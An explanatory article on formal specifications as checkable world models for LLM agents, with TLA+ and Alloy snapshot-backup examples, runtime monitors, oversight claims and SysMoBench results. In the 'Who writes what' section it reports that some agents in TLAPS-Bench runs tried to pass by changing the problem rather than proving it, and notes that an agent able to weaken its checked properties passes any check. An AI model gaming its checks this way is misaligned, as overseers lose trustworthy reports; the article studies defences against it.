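# Formal specifications as checkable world models for LLM agents

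## What it means for an agent to check a formal model before acting

A formal specification describes, in a language with exact mathematical rules, how a system can behave and what must stay true while it does. Researchers have explored such languages since the 1970s, mostly to find mistakes in software designs before anyone writes the code. A newer use is checking the actions of AI agents, which now change databases, files and bookings for people. Before acting, the agent writes a small formal description of the part of the world it is about to change. A program searches that description for sequences of actions that end badly, and the agent may then do only what the checked description permits. It is still unclear whether this makes agents easier for people to oversee, partly because "easier" can mean different things.

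### Agents, tool calls and plans

An agent is a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) that acts by calling tools. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts over tasks of many steps and works with little or no human oversight. A tool is an operation that other software can carry out, such as looking up a reservation, sending an email or deleting a file. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer lists the available tools and the form of their inputs. The language model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, but ordinary code runs the operation. The result goes back to the language model, which either requests another tool or stops. This loop repeats as often as the task needs. Software placed between the request and the operation can refuse the request.

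Checking requests one at a time catches only some mistakes. Deleting an old backup may be harmless or disastrous depending on what happened earlier, so a useful check has to cover the whole plan. Language models can write plans in English, but English does not settle what will happen. "Remove the old backups once the new ones are in place" leaves open whether "in place" means copied or tested, and what follows if the copying fails halfway. Two readers can fill those gaps differently, and a program has no rule for filling them. Jackson and Wing (1996) argue in *Lightweight formal methods* that informal notations generally cannot express behaviour, so an engineer who analyses them learns about the description but little about the thing described. For example, a program that finds a backup mentioned in an English plan still cannot confirm that one will exist after the plan is carried out.

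Fluent wording can hide errors in an agent's plan. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out that a coherent-sounding plan may still place data access before authentication. Many products have a second language model read the plan and give an opinion, but He, Desai and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTERIA* that such a judgement is probabilistic and carries no formal guarantee.

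### States, actions, invariants and counterexamples

Suppose an agent looks after the backups of a family's photographs. A *state* records which copies exist and which of them somebody has verified by restoring the pictures. An *action* changes the state by making, verifying, or deleting a copy. The family wants at least one verified backup to exist at all times. This requirement is an *invariant*, a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. To save space, the agent follows the rule that it may delete a copy only if another copy remains. At first, the only copy is a verified one from Monday. The agent makes a copy on Tuesday, does not verify it, and deletes Monday's. The rule allows both steps, but they leave the family without a verified backup, so the sequence is a *counterexample*. It shows that the agent should delete a copy only if another *verified* copy remains.

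Let B be the set of copies and V the subset that somebody has verified, with B = V = {Monday} at the start. Making a copy adds an element to B, verifying a copy adds it to V, and deleting a copy b removes b from both sets. The invariant is V ≠ ∅. The first rule permits deleting b when B has at least two elements, while the repaired rule permits it when V without b is still non-empty. Under the repaired rule, copying and verifying never remove elements from V, and deletion is allowed only if V stays non-empty, so the invariant holds however many copies the family keeps.

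The states and actions together form a *domain model*, which some authors call a world model. A *property* is a statement that must hold in the domain model, and the most common kind is an invariant. The domain model and its properties make up the *specification*. The domain model here does not include disk failures or a brother who deletes files by hand. The argument about V is conclusive for the domain model, but it protects the photographs only to the extent that the model matches the real system.

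### Alloy and TLA+

Few domain models are simple enough to check with a three-line argument, so engineers use a *model checker*, a program that searches the model's behaviours for one that breaks a property. Much of the practical experience with such checks comes from work in two languages.

Alloy, which Jackson went on to design, describes a system as sets of objects and relations between them. In an office database, one relation might link employees to departments and another departments to managers. The expression e.dept.manager denotes the manager of e's department, and e can also be a group of employees. The user adds constraints, which are logical statements that rule out arrangements the design forbids. Anything the constraints don't rule out is allowed, so the user can leave details open. Properties are written in the same notation. To check a property, the user chooses a scope, which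 limits the number of objects of each type. Alloy's tool then turns the problem into a formula of true/false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Any solution is an arrangement that obeys every constraint but breaks the property. The overview article *Alloy* works through a toy model of a browser's defence against forged requests; the full model exposed several serious flaws in browser security.

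TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's language for describing systems that change over time, especially ones with many parts running at once. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, he treats an execution as a sequence of states and each pair of successive states as a step. An initial condition gives the possible starting states, a next-state relation gives the permitted steps, and together they define a state machine. The TLA+ Wiki's first example is a clock whose only variable is the hour, which starts anywhere from 1 to 12. Each step adds one, except that 12 goes to 1. The invariant is that the hour always stays in that range. TLC, the model checker that engineers mostly use with TLA+, generates the reachable states and tests the invariant in each. Such a state machine specifies which steps may happen but doesn't require any to happen. Checking it can therefore reveal forbidden actions, such as deleting the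 last good backup, but an agent that never makes a backup would pass unless the specification includes a *fairness* condition, which requires certain steps to happen eventually. TLA+ also can't express the claim that 99 percent of executions end well, because a property fails unless it holds for every execution.

Theorem provers, the older alternative, help a person construct a mathematical proof that a design has a property. They can give stronger results, but according to the article *Alloy*, the proof often takes orders of magnitude more effort than writing the design. A failed attempt also leaves the user unsure whether the property is false or the proof is just hard to find. Model checkers run unaided and return a counterexample when the property fails. For a domain model that a language model has just drafted and that may well contain mistakes, a counterexample is usually more useful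 than a stronger result.

### What "lightweight" means

Jackson and Wing wrote for ordinary software projects, which could not afford full verification. They said a proof usually cost about ten times as much as the specification, and the specification alone often exceeded the budget. They recommended doing less in four respects.

The specification language should be partial, meaning that it limits what can be expressed, because tools can barely analyse a notation that can express anything. Jackson and Wing thought it a mistake to treat Z, a specification language built on set theory, as general-purpose mathematics. Alloy's design later followed this advice by excluding structures such as sets of sets.

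The model should also be partial, because nobody can formalise every aspect of a large system. Its author has to decide which details are worth the effort, and should know before starting what the specification is for, which risks it addresses and where it will fall short. For example, an agent that deletes photo backups needs to track which copies somebody has verified, but not the image format.

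Partial analysis is the most contentious of the four. For a sufficiently expressive language, no tool can find every error and also prove every correct design correct. Jackson and Wing would give up the proofs and keep reliable error detection. Critics objected that this turns analysis into testing, since a clean result no longer shows that errors are absent. Jackson and Wing accepted that limitation but disputed the comparison, because testing samples a minute proportion of cases and so misses bugs, while a model checker can exhaustively check an enormous number of states. This is a convincing defence of looking for errors, but weaker support for granting an agent permission to act because the search found none, as its overseer may want to do. In 1996, programmers and testers still had to work on a design after it passed its check, whereas an agent may carry out the deletion as soon as its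 plan passes.

Finally, composition is partial because a large system needs several small specifications, and Jackson and Wing conceded that engineers did not fully understand how to combine them. Thirty years later, Franco and Gershenson (2026) describe a similar difficulty for agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, showing that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. Even if the backup tools and the billing tools each pass a check, an agent or team of agents that uses both could still fail one.

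### Guaranteed Safe AI, and a smaller claim

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), the best-known proposal to put formal models at the centre of AI safety, is far more ambitious. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model corresponds to the domain model in the backup example, and the safety specification corresponds only to the properties in that example.

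The framework differs from others in the strength of the evidence it requires from the verifier, which must deliver a quantitative guarantee such as a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that bears on the safety specification, and where possible it should err on the side of including too much. Uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies the safety specification in the model for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent over a thousand steps.

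Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model adequately. The first is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This seems right, and it applies to small domain models as much as to large ones. The second is that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that someone could build such a model, not that people would have one they can trust.

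Progress has fallen short of the framework's aims. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a similar programme. Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems into tools for modelling and verification. It has also shifted away from seeking agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper", because timely international consensus now looks less likely. Franco and Gershenson give a theoretical reason for caution, which is that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With finite limits on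 memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in the worst case.

In a lightweight check, the agent describes a small part of the world, the model checker searches that description up to a stated limit, and other software blocks tool calls that fall outside it. This avoids having to predict what the language model will do. A passing check shows only that, within the stated limit, no permitted sequence of actions in the domain model breaks the specified properties. It does not give a probability or cover effects missing from the domain model, which everyone should expect to revise. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in all contexts. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, where the backup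 invariant belongs. Franco and Gershenson conclude that guardrails, whitelists and certificates can in general give only imperfect safety, and this still applies here.

Jackson and Wing argued for economy because human labour was expensive. Language models have changed that cost, since they can draft specifications and search for proofs quickly. Ammann therefore expects that as proving gets easier, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

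### The procedure

Put together, the lightweight approach has five steps.

1. The agent writes a domain model of the part of the world its task will change, along with the properties that must hold there. People may supply some of the properties. They may also supply *tool contracts*, each of which gives a precondition for calling a tool and a postcondition that its result should meet.
2. A model checker searches the domain model up to a bound on the number of objects, actors or steps. If it finds a counterexample, the agent revises its work and the search runs again.
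3. A person or a program compares the domain model with the real system, for instance by replaying recorded traces of what the system did. Engineers call this *conformance checking*. It needs repeating, because systems change and specifications *drift* away from them.
4. The agent begins to act, and a *runtime monitor* compares each proposed tool call with the specification and blocks any call that breaks it.
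5. An *overseer*, the person or team responsible for judging whether the agent may act, reviews the properties, the omissions and the bounds. This can happen before the first tool call, and again whenever a blocked call or a mismatch with the real system sends the agent back to revise.

Parts of this sequence already exist. Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, verifies a formal plan before any tool call and then monitors the calls. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes a loop for unfamiliar environments. A language model writes a formal world model, a verifier returns counterexamples, the language model revises, and the agent's experience feeds the next round. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the loop. In any version of the revision step, an agent that may weaken the properties it is checked against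 can pass any check, so it matters who has the right to change them.

### Three meanings of "easier to oversee"

A runtime monitor could stop all rule-breaking even if the overseer understood nothing of what the agent was doing, and a very clear specification could leave the agent's behavior unchanged. "Easier to oversee" therefore covers at least three claims that each need separate evidence.

One claim is that the agent violates stated rules less often. He et al. measure this as conformance, which means that every tool call satisfies its contract and every policy rule holds over the whole trace. This is the easiest claim to test because a program can do the counting. But the count covers only written rules, and an agent that does nothing scores perfectly. Dantas et al. favour a stricter measure, on which such an agent scores zero. It is the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that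 the agent completes correctly and without violating the safety property.

Another claim is that checking a plan against a formal model exposes errors earlier and with a cause that someone can locate. Jackson and Wing valued analysis mainly because it exposes mistakes while they are still easy to fix, which for an agent means before the first irreversible tool call. Evidence for this claim should show how many errors surface before that call, and whether the report identifies the faulty step and the rule it breaks. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the verifier rejects a plan to cancel an airline reservation because the plan omits the check that no flight on it has already departed. A log written after the cancellation could reveal the same omission, but too late to be of much use. It also matters who receives the diagnosis, because the overseer learns nothing from the error if the agent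 repairs the plan by itself and discards the counterexample.

The remaining claim is that a specification helps people judge the agent more accurately, or just as accurately with less effort. Casper and colleagues consider it impossible for humans to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see constant confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny. They list reviewing plans before execution among the remedies. A specification could suit that purpose, since one property may cover hundreds of tool calls. Language models' explanations of their own reasoning do not always match how they reached an answer, whereas the monitor enforces the specification whether or not the explanation was accurate. But the notation is unfamiliar. Lamport acknowledges that some engineers find TLA+ intimidating at first, and a reviewer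 who cannot read a specification may simply trust the word "verified". Testing the claim requires an experiment that gives human reviewers sound and faulty agent plans, with and without the specification, and compares their mistakes and the time they take.

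## Writing the model

A database version of the photo-backup problem illustrates most of the choices in writing a domain model. A company's database has n snapshots, each of which is absent, unverified or verified. The system makes new snapshots by copying the database, and verifies them by restoring the data. One or more *deleters*, which may be agents, scheduled jobs or people, remove snapshots to free up space. A deleter picks a snapshot only after seeing that a different one is verified, and deletes its pick in a later step. The invariant is that at least one verified snapshot exists.

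### Which actions and actors to include

The agent's own tool calls are rarely the only actions a model needs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how engineers who had used TLA+ on ten large systems write a specification. They write the properties first, then an abstract version of the design and its environment, in which network errors, disk errors, crashes, restarts and actions by human operators can happen at any point. The engineers found this much less error-prone than listing what might go wrong, because people who make such lists stop long before they reach the rare combinations.

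The outside actors that matter most to an agent are those that can write to the same objects. The snapshot invariant holds with one deleter, but two can break it, because each may be relying on the snapshot that the other has picked to delete. If the agent modeled only its own actions, the checker would pass a plan that is unsafe whenever the nightly clean-up job is running.

A read also belongs in the domain model if a later decision depends on it. Reading the snapshots doesn't change the database, but the information may be out of date by the time the deleter uses it. If the author merged picking a snapshot and deleting it into one step, nothing could happen in between, so this problem could not occur in the domain model. Merging them is correct only if the real database reads and deletes in one indivisible operation.

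A forgotten constraint is easier to notice than a forgotten action. Alloy allows anything that the constraints don't rule out, so forgetting one usually produces a bogus counterexample. Jackson's browser model in *Alloy*, for instance, at first produced a request embedded in the response to that same request. Forgetting an action, by contrast, removes behaviours, so the check may pass with no sign that anything is missing. It is therefore safer to start with an environment that can do almost anything and restrict it only to rule out bogus counterexamples. Jackson also advises assuming as little as possible about the environment, since any assumption may turn out to be false.

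But if the model let a disk failure destroy any snapshot at any time, no rule for deleters would preserve the invariant, because a failure might destroy the last verified copy. The author would have to limit the number of failures or weaken the invariant. An overseer should know that the version below assumes verified snapshots stay intact until somebody deletes them.

### How much detail to keep

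A detail usually belongs in the model if a property or an action's precondition depends on it. The snapshot example leaves out sizes and storage locations because no property or precondition depends on them.

The right level of detail also depends on what the agent is about to do. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of proof tasks for AI agents, includes two TLA+ descriptions of ZooKeeper, a service that keeps data consistent across several servers. In the 994-line description of the protocol, a server that has fallen behind catches up by copying the leader's entire log. The 1,840-line description of the implementation also covers sending only the missing entries, cutting off entries that conflict, and transferring a snapshot. An agent that is about to repair a server by cutting off part of its log needs the longer description, though the shorter one is enough for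 studying the protocol's basic idea.

Much of this detail can be written once and reused. The article *Alloy* mentions a web-security project with a 2,000-line shared library. Each of the five mechanisms the project analysed needed only 20 to 214 more lines. A company could keep a reviewed description of its database and let the agent add a few lines for each task, so the overseer would have much less to read.

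Adding detail to the model does not help with every problem. Suppose a server slows down briefly, its clients time out and try again, and the extra load slows it further. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that the engineers knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool would predict such a slowdown. An agent could therefore keep a verified snapshot at all times and still make the database unusable because its clean-up overloads the disks.

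### Which properties to state

Properties come in two main kinds. A *safety* property rules out something bad, such as losing the last verified snapshot. A *liveness* property requires something to happen eventually, such as the verification of every new copy. The snapshot invariant is a safety property, so an overseer who also wants space to be freed has to state that as a separate property.

The invariant is also weaker than it may sound. A verified snapshot from three years ago satisfies it, though restoring that snapshot would lose three years of data. If the company needs a recent snapshot, the property has to include a limit on age, and the domain model has to record each snapshot's age.

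Jackson argues in *Alloy* that designs usually fail because nobody knew the right requirement, and less often because they violated a known one. A check is only as useful as the property it tests. One remedy is simulation, where the user asks the tool for examples of permitted behaviour without specifying a property. If the tool shows a run that ends with a single surviving snapshot, the database's owner may well ask how old that snapshot is. Jackson's team underestimated the value of simulation when they developed Alloy.

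### The example in TLA+

In TLA+, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "there exists" and `#` means "is not equal to". A prime, as in `status'`, marks a variable's value after the step. The author first declares the variables and the possible starting states:

```tla
---------------- MODULE Snapshots ----------------
CONSTANTS Snapshot, Deleter, None  \* None means "nothing picked"
VARIABLES status,  \* status[s]: "absent", "unverified" or "verified"
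          picked   \* picked[d]: the snapshot d means to delete, or None

\* Start from any arrangement with at least one verified snapshot.
Init == /\ status \in [Snapshot -> {"absent", "unverified", "verified"}]
        /\ \E s \in Snapshot : status[s] = "verified"
        /\ picked = [d \in Deleter |-> None]
```

Each action lists the conditions under which it can happen, then its effects. `EXCEPT` changes only one entry of a table.

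```tla
Copy(s) ==        \* a new copy, which nobody has verified yet
  /\ status[s] = "absent"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![s] = "unverified"]
  /\ UNCHANGED picked

Verify(s) ==
  /\ status[s] = "unverified"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![s] = "verified"]
  /\ UNCHANGED picked

Pick(d, s) ==     \* d sees another verified snapshot t and picks s
  /\ picked[d] = None
  /\ status[s] # "absent"
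  /\ \E t \in Snapshot \ {s} : status[t] = "verified"
  /\ picked' = [picked EXCEPT ![d] = s]
  /\ UNCHANGED status

Delete(d) ==      \* later, d deletes its pick without looking again
  /\ picked[d] # None
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![picked[d]] = "absent"]
  /\ picked' = [picked EXCEPT ![d] = None]

Next == \/ \E s \in Snapshot : Copy(s) \/ Verify(s)
        \/ \E d \in Deleter : Delete(d) \/ (\E s \in Snapshot : Pick(d, s))

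Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<status, picked>>

SomeVerified == \E s \in Snapshot : status[s] = "verified"  \* the invariant
==================================================
```

`Next` permits any action whose conditions hold, in any order. The specification's writer doesn't have to think of the awkward orderings, because the model checker tries them all. This makes TLA+ a good fit for concurrent steps, and it also handles complicated data. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that one engineer wrote the same concurrent algorithm in Alloy and TLA+. Both languages could handle it, but the engineers found no practical way in Alloy to represent data such as changing sequences of nested records, and several of their later specifications would have been infeasible in it. The drawback of TLA+ is an unfamiliar notation that requires each action to account for every variable, which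 is why `UNCHANGED` appears so often.

### The example in Alloy

That comparison predates version 6 of Alloy, which added the keyword `var` for things that change, the prime for the next state, and operators such as `always`. In Alloy, the sets a snapshot belongs to represent its status. An absent snapshot is outside `Present`, and an unverified one is in `Present` but not in `Verified`.

```alloy
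sig Snapshot {}
var sig Present in Snapshot {}   -- snapshots that exist now
var sig Verified in Present {}   -- those that somebody has verified
sig Deleter { var picked: lone Snapshot }  -- at most one pick each

pred copy[s: Snapshot] {
  s not in Present
  Present' = Present + s and Verified' = Verified and picked' = picked
}
pred verify[s: Snapshot] {
  s in Present - Verified
  Verified' = Verified + s and Present' = Present and picked' = picked
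}
pred pick[d: Deleter, s: Snapshot] {
  no d.picked and s in Present
  some Verified - s              -- another verified snapshot exists
  picked' = picked + d->s and Present' = Present and Verified' = Verified
}
pred delete[d: Deleter] {
  some d.picked
  Present' = Present - d.picked and Verified' = Verified - d.picked
  picked' = picked - d->Snapshot
}
pred idle { Present' = Present and Verified' = Verified and picked' = picked }

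fact Behaviour {
  some Verified and no picked    -- applies to the first state only
  always (idle
    or (some s: Snapshot | copy[s] or verify[s])
    or (some d: Deleter | delete[d] or (some s: Snapshot | pick[d, s])))
}
assert SomeVerified { always some Verified }
```

The two versions describe the same system, and neither language has a clear advantage here. Alloy is well suited to working out who has permission to delete. Suppose people belong to groups, groups belong to other groups, and some groups may delete certain snapshots. The expression `(u + u.^memberOf).mayDelete` then gives everything that user u can delete, through any chain of memberships. Alloy's tool can also search for an arrangement of groups in which a temporary contractor can delete the last verified snapshot.

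Alloy is weaker on arithmetic. It treats numbers as strings of bits, which makes the analysis scale poorly, according to the article *Alloy*. That article, which also predates version 6, describes analyses as typically limited to short sequences of steps. Alloy would suit an agent that edits access rights, but not one that moves money between accounts over many steps.

### Planning languages

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, comes from research on automated planning. A PDDL model lists objects, facts that can be true or false of them, and actions with preconditions and effects. A planner looks for a sequence of actions from the starting state to a goal, such as "three snapshots are absent and one is verified". PDDL suits an agent that needs a plan as well as a check.

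A planner looks for one sequence of actions that works, while a safety check has to consider every sequence that could happen. If the nightly job and the agent can both delete, the planner will schedule them to take turns, even though nobody controls the nightly job. An engineer can get around this by making the bad state the goal, so that any plan the planner finds is a counterexample. Another reported limitation is that PDDL plans work with simple facts and lack rich data types, so amounts, dates and the contents of a customer's order are awkward to express.

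### Tool contracts and rules over traces

An author can also leave out the state of the world and constrain only the tool calls. The contract for a deletion tool might require that the named snapshot exists, and promise that it is absent afterwards. Rules over the trace then relate calls to one another. In the notation that He and colleagues use, the picking rule might become

∀ d : Delete. ∃ v : Check. v ≺ d ∧ v.snapshot ≠ d.snapshot ∧ v.result = verified

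For every deletion d, in other words, there must be an earlier check v of a different snapshot that came back as verified.

Such rules stay close to the wording of company policies, and software between the agent and its tools can enforce them directly. The rules can also track where data came from. One airline rule requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier look-up of the reservation, which prevents the language model from making up a figure. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a library of contracts that works unchanged for any agent or language model with the same tool interface.

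The snapshot rule above fails to protect the snapshots because, like any rule over a trace, it describes only what the agent did and saw, while the invariant is about the database. An agent can check snapshots A and B, then delete both, and each deletion will follow a check of the other snapshot. Forbidding other deletions between the check and the deletion would fix this for a single agent, but it would not cover the nightly job, whose deletions never appear in the agent's trace.

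Some systems narrow this gap. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, including across several agents. Its rules can block an email to an outsider if it depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, but allow an email that depends only on public information. The policy engine in *Tether* (2026) checks the policy itself. The user names a bad state, and the engine searches for a proof that permitted actions never reach it, or for a counterexample.

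For the snapshots, it makes sense to use a TLA+ domain model to work out which rule is safe and a tool contract to enforce that rule. The two have to match, so if the model checks and deletes in one step, the tool must too.

### Who writes what

An agent can draft most of this, but it should not make the final decision about what counts as passing. A workable division is as follows.

| Part | Who drafts it | Who can change it once checking starts |
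|---|---|---|
| Properties | People, or the agent as suggestions | People only |
| Tool contracts | The people who maintain the tools, with the agent's help | People only |
| Domain model | The agent, preferably from a shared description | The agent, with each change visible to the overseer |
| Plan | The agent | The agent, followed by a new check |
| Bounds and model checker | People | People only |

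Language models may not be able to choose the properties alone. Hillel Wayne, an experienced TLA+ user, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) that beginners get poor results when they have AI write their formal specifications. Wayne had earlier argued that the same tools greatly help experts. This is one practitioner's impression, with a single project as its case study, but it fits the idea that somebody has to know what the system is for.

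The stronger argument for locking the properties is that agents may try to pass by changing the problem instead of solving it, as some did in Cheng and colleagues' runs. To guard against this, the benchmark makes the TLA+ specification and the statements to prove read-only. The agent writes in marked regions of a separate file, where it may add definitions, intermediate results and imports from fixed libraries, but no new assumptions, axioms, constants or variables. A proof counts only if every intermediate result it relies on is also proved. Grading takes place in a fresh, isolated environment with the original files and unmodified tools, and only the agent's proof file carries over.

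An agent checking its own plan could work under nearly the same rules. `SomeVerified` would sit in a read-only file, a separate machine would run the final check, and the agent would send any new assumption to the overseer as a question. One difference is harder to remove, which is that the agent here also drafts the domain model, whereas in the benchmark it receives a finished specification (although even those contained dozens of faults). The invariant refers to `status`, whose meaning depends on the actions that change it. If the agent mistakenly wrote `Copy` so that new snapshots started out verified, the invariant would no longer protect anything, even though its text was unchanged. People therefore need to approve the invariant, the terms it uses, and every action that changes those terms (here `Copy`, `Verify` and `Delete`).

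### Matching formulas to a written policy

Many organisations already have written rules, which allow a simple test for missing properties. He et al. have a language model draft formulas from the policy and the tool descriptions. People then inspect the drafts, partly by going through the policy clause by clause. Every rule about changing the system's state that software could enforce by watching tool calls must map to at least one formula. The airline, retail and computer-task policies in their evaluation had 24, 33 and 41 formulas, respectively.

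Suppose the company's backup policy requires a verified snapshot at all times, forbids deleting anything less than a day old, requires the on-call engineer's consent, and asks staff to explain deletions politely. The verified snapshot requirement maps to `SomeVerified`, and the consent requirement could become a rule over the trace. The age limit has no counterpart because the snapshot example doesn't include ages, so the author must either add them or tell the overseer about the gap. The check can't cover politeness because no tool call reveals it.

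Palumbo and colleagues number the requirements, then look for requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement. A language model then translates each rule back into English without seeing the original wording, and afterward compares its translation with the requirement.

These mappings catch forgotten clauses more reliably than wrong formulas. When he and colleagues later audited their results, they still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a drafted rule for the clause "authenticate the user before any action". The rule blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. A coverage check would have counted that clause as covered. The paper's system used simple automatic comparisons between the drafted rules and the tool descriptions,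 and it repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts and 13 percent of the retail drafts for faults of this general sort.

Rules that are merely too strict are harder to spot. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline policy five times and tested each translation on 15 simulated conversations. Two matched the hand-written policy's perfect score, but the worst completed only ten. Seven of the eight failures across all five translations came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main fault was a rule that required a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation, although the policy requires one only when the customer relies on insurance. Every translation had matched a language-model judge's verdicts on all the recorded decisions used to build it. But the recordings contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had classed them all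 as violations, so a rule against all cancellations would have matched too. Drafted rules need testing on requests that the policy allows as well as requests it forbids.

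## How accurately language models write these models

If the agent drafts the domain model, the check is only as reliable as that draft. The strongest language models now write valid TLA+ almost every time. They are worse at describing how a particular system behaves, and their mistakes are easy to miss because a wrong description can look polished and run without errors.

### SysMoBench

The most detailed evidence comes from *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which gives language models the source code of eleven real systems and asks for a TLA+ domain model of each. The simplest system, at 213 lines of code, is a spinlock, a lock that waiting threads keep trying to acquire until it is free. The largest, at 5,360 lines, is ZooKeeper's procedure for electing a leader among its servers. Several systems use Raft, a protocol for keeping identical logs on several servers. The instructions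 list which actions to include and which to leave out, so people have already made many of the hard choices about scope and detail.

The benchmark scores each draft in four phases:

1. *Syntax.* A parser checks whether the draft is valid TLA+. A draft whose actions are all valid separately but don't fit together gets half marks.
2. *Running under TLC.* TLC explores the domain model without testing any properties. The score is the share of actions that occur without an error.
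3. *Conformance.* The benchmark compares the domain model with traces of the real system.
4. *Invariants.* TLC tests properties that experts wrote for the system, including some liveness properties. The score is the share that hold.

A draft must fully pass the syntax phase to reach the others. In the benchmark's code repository, sys-intelligence's *SysMoBench*, the first two phases each count for 15 percent of the overall score, and the last two each count for 35 percent.

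The current version tests conformance by cutting each trace into pieces, as the benchmark's team explained in a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. Each piece (s, A, t) consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. TLC checks each piece separately to see whether the domain model allows A to lead from s to t. This means the formula for A must be true when the unprimed variables take their values from s and the primed ones from t.

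Suppose a trace of the snapshot database shows that Tuesday's snapshot was absent, the system copied it, and it was then unverified. If the specification's `Copy` action wrongly marks new snapshots as verified, this piece of the trace fails, and the author knows to fix `Copy`. TLC can still test the rest of the trace because each piece starts from a recorded state.

These pieces test only whether the domain model allows what the system did. They don't reveal whether it also allows things the system would never do. If the author forgot the preconditions of `Pick`, every recorded pick would still pass. The invariant phase can catch this sort of mistake, because without those preconditions TLC would find that even a single deleter could remove the last verified snapshot.

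### Results on the eleven systems

In the original 2025 tests, the language models did well on the spinlock but badly on Etcd Raft, the Raft code in a widely used database. Of the four language models prompted directly, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote valid TLA+ for Etcd Raft, and its conformance score was 8 percent. Across the systems, the drafts violated only 8 percent of the safety properties but 42 percent of the liveness properties, often because fairness conditions were missing or wrong.

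In the May 2026 rerun, most language models scored near 100 percent on syntax, but scores for running under TLC ranged from 30 to 92 percent. The article gives averages of about 46 percent for conformance and 41 percent for invariants, even for the latest leading language models. Invariant scores ranged from 16 to 81 percent, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest. Most of the low scores came from the distributed systems, while simple locks caused few problems.

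Scores are higher on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the eleven general-purpose language models average about 70 percent for conformance and 62 percent for invariants. The best three score between 84 and 88 percent for conformance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score on Redis Raft is 25 percent in the article but 75 percent on the leaderboard. The team may have rerun or rescored the drafts, so the article's averages are best treated as a low estimate. Even on the leaderboard's figures, the best language models get a substantial share of real behaviour wrong.

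### Two errors in the ZooKeeper election

The SIGOPS article examines two mistakes in a Claude Sonnet draft. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes in numbered rounds, and each server tracks which round it is in.

In the real code, a server stores incoming votes in a table with one entry per sender, so a sender's new vote replaces its old one. The draft put the votes in a set and kept adding to it:

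recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

Suppose server B votes for C in one round and for A in the next. The real table contains only B's vote for A, but the draft's set contains both. A later step that counts votes to find a majority can therefore start from a state the real system never enters. The conformance test exposes the error because the recorded state has one vote from B and the draft's state has two.

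The other mistake concerns messages from a later round. When a real server receives one, it first raises its own round number to match and then processes the vote. The draft merged these steps into one action with the precondition

m.electionEpoch ≤ logicalClock[s]

where the left side is the message's round and the right side is the server's. If the server is in round 1 and the message comes from round 2, the precondition requires 2 ≤ 1, so the action can't happen. Real servers go through this situation in every election.

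For an agent that needs permission to act, the merged precondition is the more worrying mistake because it leaves out behaviour. A missing behaviour can't produce a counterexample, so a dangerous plan may pass. Extra votes may produce a false counterexample, but that at least gives someone a reason to check the draft.

### Why a textbook answer gets so far

Both mistakes come from following a standard pattern instead of the code. Collecting votes in a growing set is common in formal-methods textbooks. The team had noticed the same problem when Claude's specification of Etcd's Raft code closely resembled the appendix of the original Raft paper.

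A recited specification passes the syntax phase because the published examples are valid TLA+. It also tends to run, because the textbook protocol is coherent. Neither phase compares the draft with Etcd's code. The invariant phase may not reveal the problem either, since a textbook protocol should satisfy the properties its designers intended. One 2025 draft for Etcd Raft satisfied 92 percent of the invariants but matched only 15 percent of the recorded kinds of action in the code, so an overseer who saw only the invariant result would trust the draft far too much.

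*SysMoBench* (2026), a blog review that shares the benchmark's name, asks whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction. The concern is reasonable because the traces record actions at a fixed level of detail, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a coarser draft could fail. A draft with a low score may therefore still be useful for its purpose. But the ZooKeeper mistakes change which elections are possible, so they aren't harmless simplifications.

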